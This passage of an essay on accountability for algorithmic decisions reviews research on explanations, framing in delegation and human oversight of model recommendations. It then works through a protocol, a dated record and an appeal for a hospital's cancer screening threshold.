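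Three of the researchers, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, later tested part of the argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). In three studies with 1,153 people, simple explanations did not change how much people blamed an AI system, its developers or its users. When the explanation was openly discriminatory, for example because it cited race or gender, people blamed the developers and users more, but not the system. The earlier paper had warned of the opposite effect. The studies didn't measure blame on the people subject to the decision, so they did not test the worry about a false sense of control.

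Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* that a person who acts on a system's recommendation can be properly responsible only if they have an explanation of it. In *That wasn't me!*, Schmidt gives the example of recruiters who receive an explanation of a recommendation not to invite an applicant. If they follow the recommendation anyway, they understand the moral significance of what they are doing and others can hold them accountable.

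Schmidt and colleagues want explanations for the person who decides, while Lima and colleagues worry mainly about what explanations do to the people affected, so their positions are compatible. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) adds a reason to treat the two kinds of explanation differently. In law, having to give reasons restrains the person who decides. Explanations that a machine generates for the people affected largely fail to restrain that person, though they can make the decision seem more authoritative.

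The head should therefore see the learned weights before approving them, and the patient should receive the head's own reasons. Lima and colleagues also recommend that explanations avoid presenting the algorithm as an agent. A patient who reads "The head of screening set the limit at 20%" rather than "the system assessed your scan as low priority" knows whom to ask.

### Making people say what they want

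In the die-roll studies, people cheated most when they could give a machine a vague goal. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested whether showing people exactly what the machine will do reduces cheating. All 788 participants set a dial that controlled how a machine reported their rolls, and half could preview the machine's reports at each setting. They used the preview, trying 7.5 settings on average compared with 2.8 in the other half, but they asked for just as much cheating.

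Changing the labels on the dial worked better. When its ends read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", the share of people who asked for the most cheating fell from 31% to 20%, and the share who asked for none rose from 11% to 30%.

This suggests that a head who knows exactly what a threshold does may still not think about what it means for patients. The programme could ask the head to state the trade-off in ordinary words and sign the statement. But setting a threshold isn't a form of cheating, and loaded words would push the head in one direction. "We will send home people with almost a one in five chance of cancer" makes 20% sound reckless, while "For the last cancer we find, four healthy people will have a biopsy" makes it sound overcautious. A fair statement needs both sentences and the head's reason for accepting them.

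A signature can become a formality, but the head is less likely to sign without thinking if they first have to defend the statement to someone who would have chosen differently.

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Nils Köbis, one of the researchers behind the die-roll studies, calls for logs of what people delegate and for limits on vague instructions in areas such as healthcare. Zoe Rahwan, his colleague on those studies, warns that a log might record that someone asked a machine to "maximize my profit" without making clear whether they meant it innocently. Requiring a written reason would give a reviewer a claim to check against later events, though it wouldn't stop someone from lying.

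Rahwan also reports that about 75% of people who had tried both delegating such tasks and doing them themselves preferred to do them themselves, and concludes that systems should not force anyone to delegate. The head should likewise be free to skip the elicitation and write a threshold into the policy by hand.

### When a second look is only a formality

Many organisations expect a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, finds mixed evidence on whether reviewers follow a model's advice. In one study judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, while in others people often overrode AI recommendations. In another study, of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, possibly because they were better at identifying what mattered in the additional information they had. Letting reviewers override a model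 may therefore help only when they are able to make better decisions than the model.

Laboratory results also vary. *Man and machine* reports that people in research by Green and Chen (2019) predicted more accurately with an algorithm's advice than without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes work by the same two researchers in which a risk score did not make decisions about defendants more accurate and, in some conditions, widened racial disparities.

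Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, which most need correcting. Most studies of oversight use artificial tasks, and researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in real settings, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

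Heavy workloads lead reviewers to rubber-stamp recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several countermeasures. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, and give a reason whether they agree or disagree. Managers can give them enough time to think, and can audit some of the cases in which they agreed. An agreement rate of 99% could mean that the model is excellent or that reviewers aren't checking its recommendations. To find out which, a screening programme could include old scans paired with deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many of the errors radiologists catch.

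Reviewers also need to see the right cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer. If radiologists review only the scans the model flags, they can correct false alarms but will never find cancers the model missed.

A review of the head's trade-off should concentrate on patients whose treatment would change if the weights changed slightly. A random sample of all scans isn't ideal here either, because most patients have a risk so low or so high that any reasonable weights would lead to the same treatment. If a doctor finds that many of the borderline patients should have had a follow-up, the head has a reason to reconsider the threshold.

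### Undecided cases, records and appeals

Sometimes the decision-maker has no preference for a reviewer to check. Some people, for example, would rather flip a coin than choose between kidney patients. A model could return such cases to the decision-maker instead of predicting a preference that doesn't exist, but the decision-maker may not want them back. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in moral psychology showing that people often "do not want to play god" and would rather someone or something else took responsibility.

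Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that cases in which a person's reasons don't settle what to do are a problem for a well-known account of human control. On that account, a system must respond to people's reasons, and somebody must understand the system and be able to influence it. If the head's reasons allow any threshold between 14% and 25%, a system that always uses 20% is responding to something other than those reasons.

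In screening, doctors could explain what a follow-up involves to patients whose risk falls within the head's range, and let them decide whether to have one. The head would then have to justify only the range, not a precise figure they never believed in. These conversations take up doctors' time, so the approach works only if the range is narrow enough.

A forum also needs to know what the head approved and when. Lima and colleagues (2022) recommend Cobbe and colleagues' reviewability framework, which means keeping suitable records from the decision to commission a system through any later investigation. *Beyond accuracy* adds that organisations should record who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. For a preference model, the record should include every version of the weights and every case in which someone overrode the result. Someone also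 has to review the record for patterns, such as radiologists repeatedly overriding the model for the same kind of patient, which may mean the weights are wrong.

Repeating the elicitation can show whether the head's preferences have changed. Boerstler and colleagues' two-week studies can't show how often a programme should repeat it, but events such as a new treatment or a new head clearly call for doing so. The analyst should hide the old weights during the questions so that the head doesn't try to reproduce them.

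Finally, the patient needs somewhere to complain. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which being able to contest a decision made the process seem fairer to people, while human oversight had no detectable effect. But an appeal can seem fair without changing anything, so whoever hears it needs the power to reverse decisions and suspend the weights, not just to forward the head's explanation.

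### A protocol for the head of screening

Before the first question, the hospital's board records that the head will set the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms, and that a panel of two patients, a radiologist and a statistician will scrutinise it. The panel does not report to the head and can suspend the policy. The board also lists events that require a review, including any change in what happens after a positive scan. The analyst declares any ties to vendors and tells the head that the answers will decide which patients the programme calls back. The head writes down a first guess that a missed cancer is about as bad as five false alarms.

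The comparison screens show how many cancers each classifier catches and misses, and state that a false alarm usually means a biopsy. The head can answer "can't say". The analyst repeats the questions two weeks later. Both times, the head is sure that a missed cancer is at least as bad as three false alarms and no worse than six, but can't be more precise. These limits correspond to thresholds of 25% and about 14%, and the first guess falls between them.

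The analyst then shows the head some of the people affected. Of every 10,000 people screened, about 150 have an estimated risk between 8% and 14%, and about 16 of those 150 have cancer. Calling them all back would find the 16 cancers and raise 134 false alarms, or about eight for each cancer. The head decides that this is too many, and signs a statement:

> We call back everyone whose estimated risk of cancer is above 25%, and send home everyone below 14%. In between, a doctor explains the risk and the patient decides. Some of the people we send home will have cancer. We accept this because finding one more of those cancers would mean putting at least six healthy people through a biopsy.

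The panel questions the head about the statement and the hospital publishes it. Each month, a radiologist judges a sample of scans before seeing the model's estimates, including scans from patients the programme sent home. The programme keeps a dated record, which a year later includes these entries:

| Date | Event | Who has to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | The limits of 14% and 25% take effect | The head |
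| 1 June | A blood test replaces the biopsy after a positive scan, and the laboratory informs the head | The head, if no review follows |
| 20 June | The programme sends home a patient with an estimated risk of 12% | The head for the limit, the developer for the estimate |
| 4 February | The patient, who has a tumour, complains | |

The head personally writes back to the patient, explaining that the estimate was 12%, that about 12 in 100 patients with that estimate have cancer, and that the head set the limit at 14% to spare healthy people a biopsy. The patient replies that the hospital had already stopped doing those biopsies by the time of the scan, and appeals to the panel.

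The record shows that the patient is right. The new blood test should have triggered a review, and the head knew about it but did nothing. The reason in the signed statement was good in January but no longer applied on 20 June. The head admits this to the panel and apologises to the patient.

The panel suspends the limits and orders a new elicitation, in which a false alarm means a blood test. The head now considers a missed cancer as bad as up to 12 false alarms, which moves the lower limit to about 8%. Under that limit, a doctor would have explained the risk to this patient in June and offered the test. The panel can't undo the delay. But it tells the programme to offer the blood test to everyone it has sent home since 1 June with an estimated risk between 8% and 14%.
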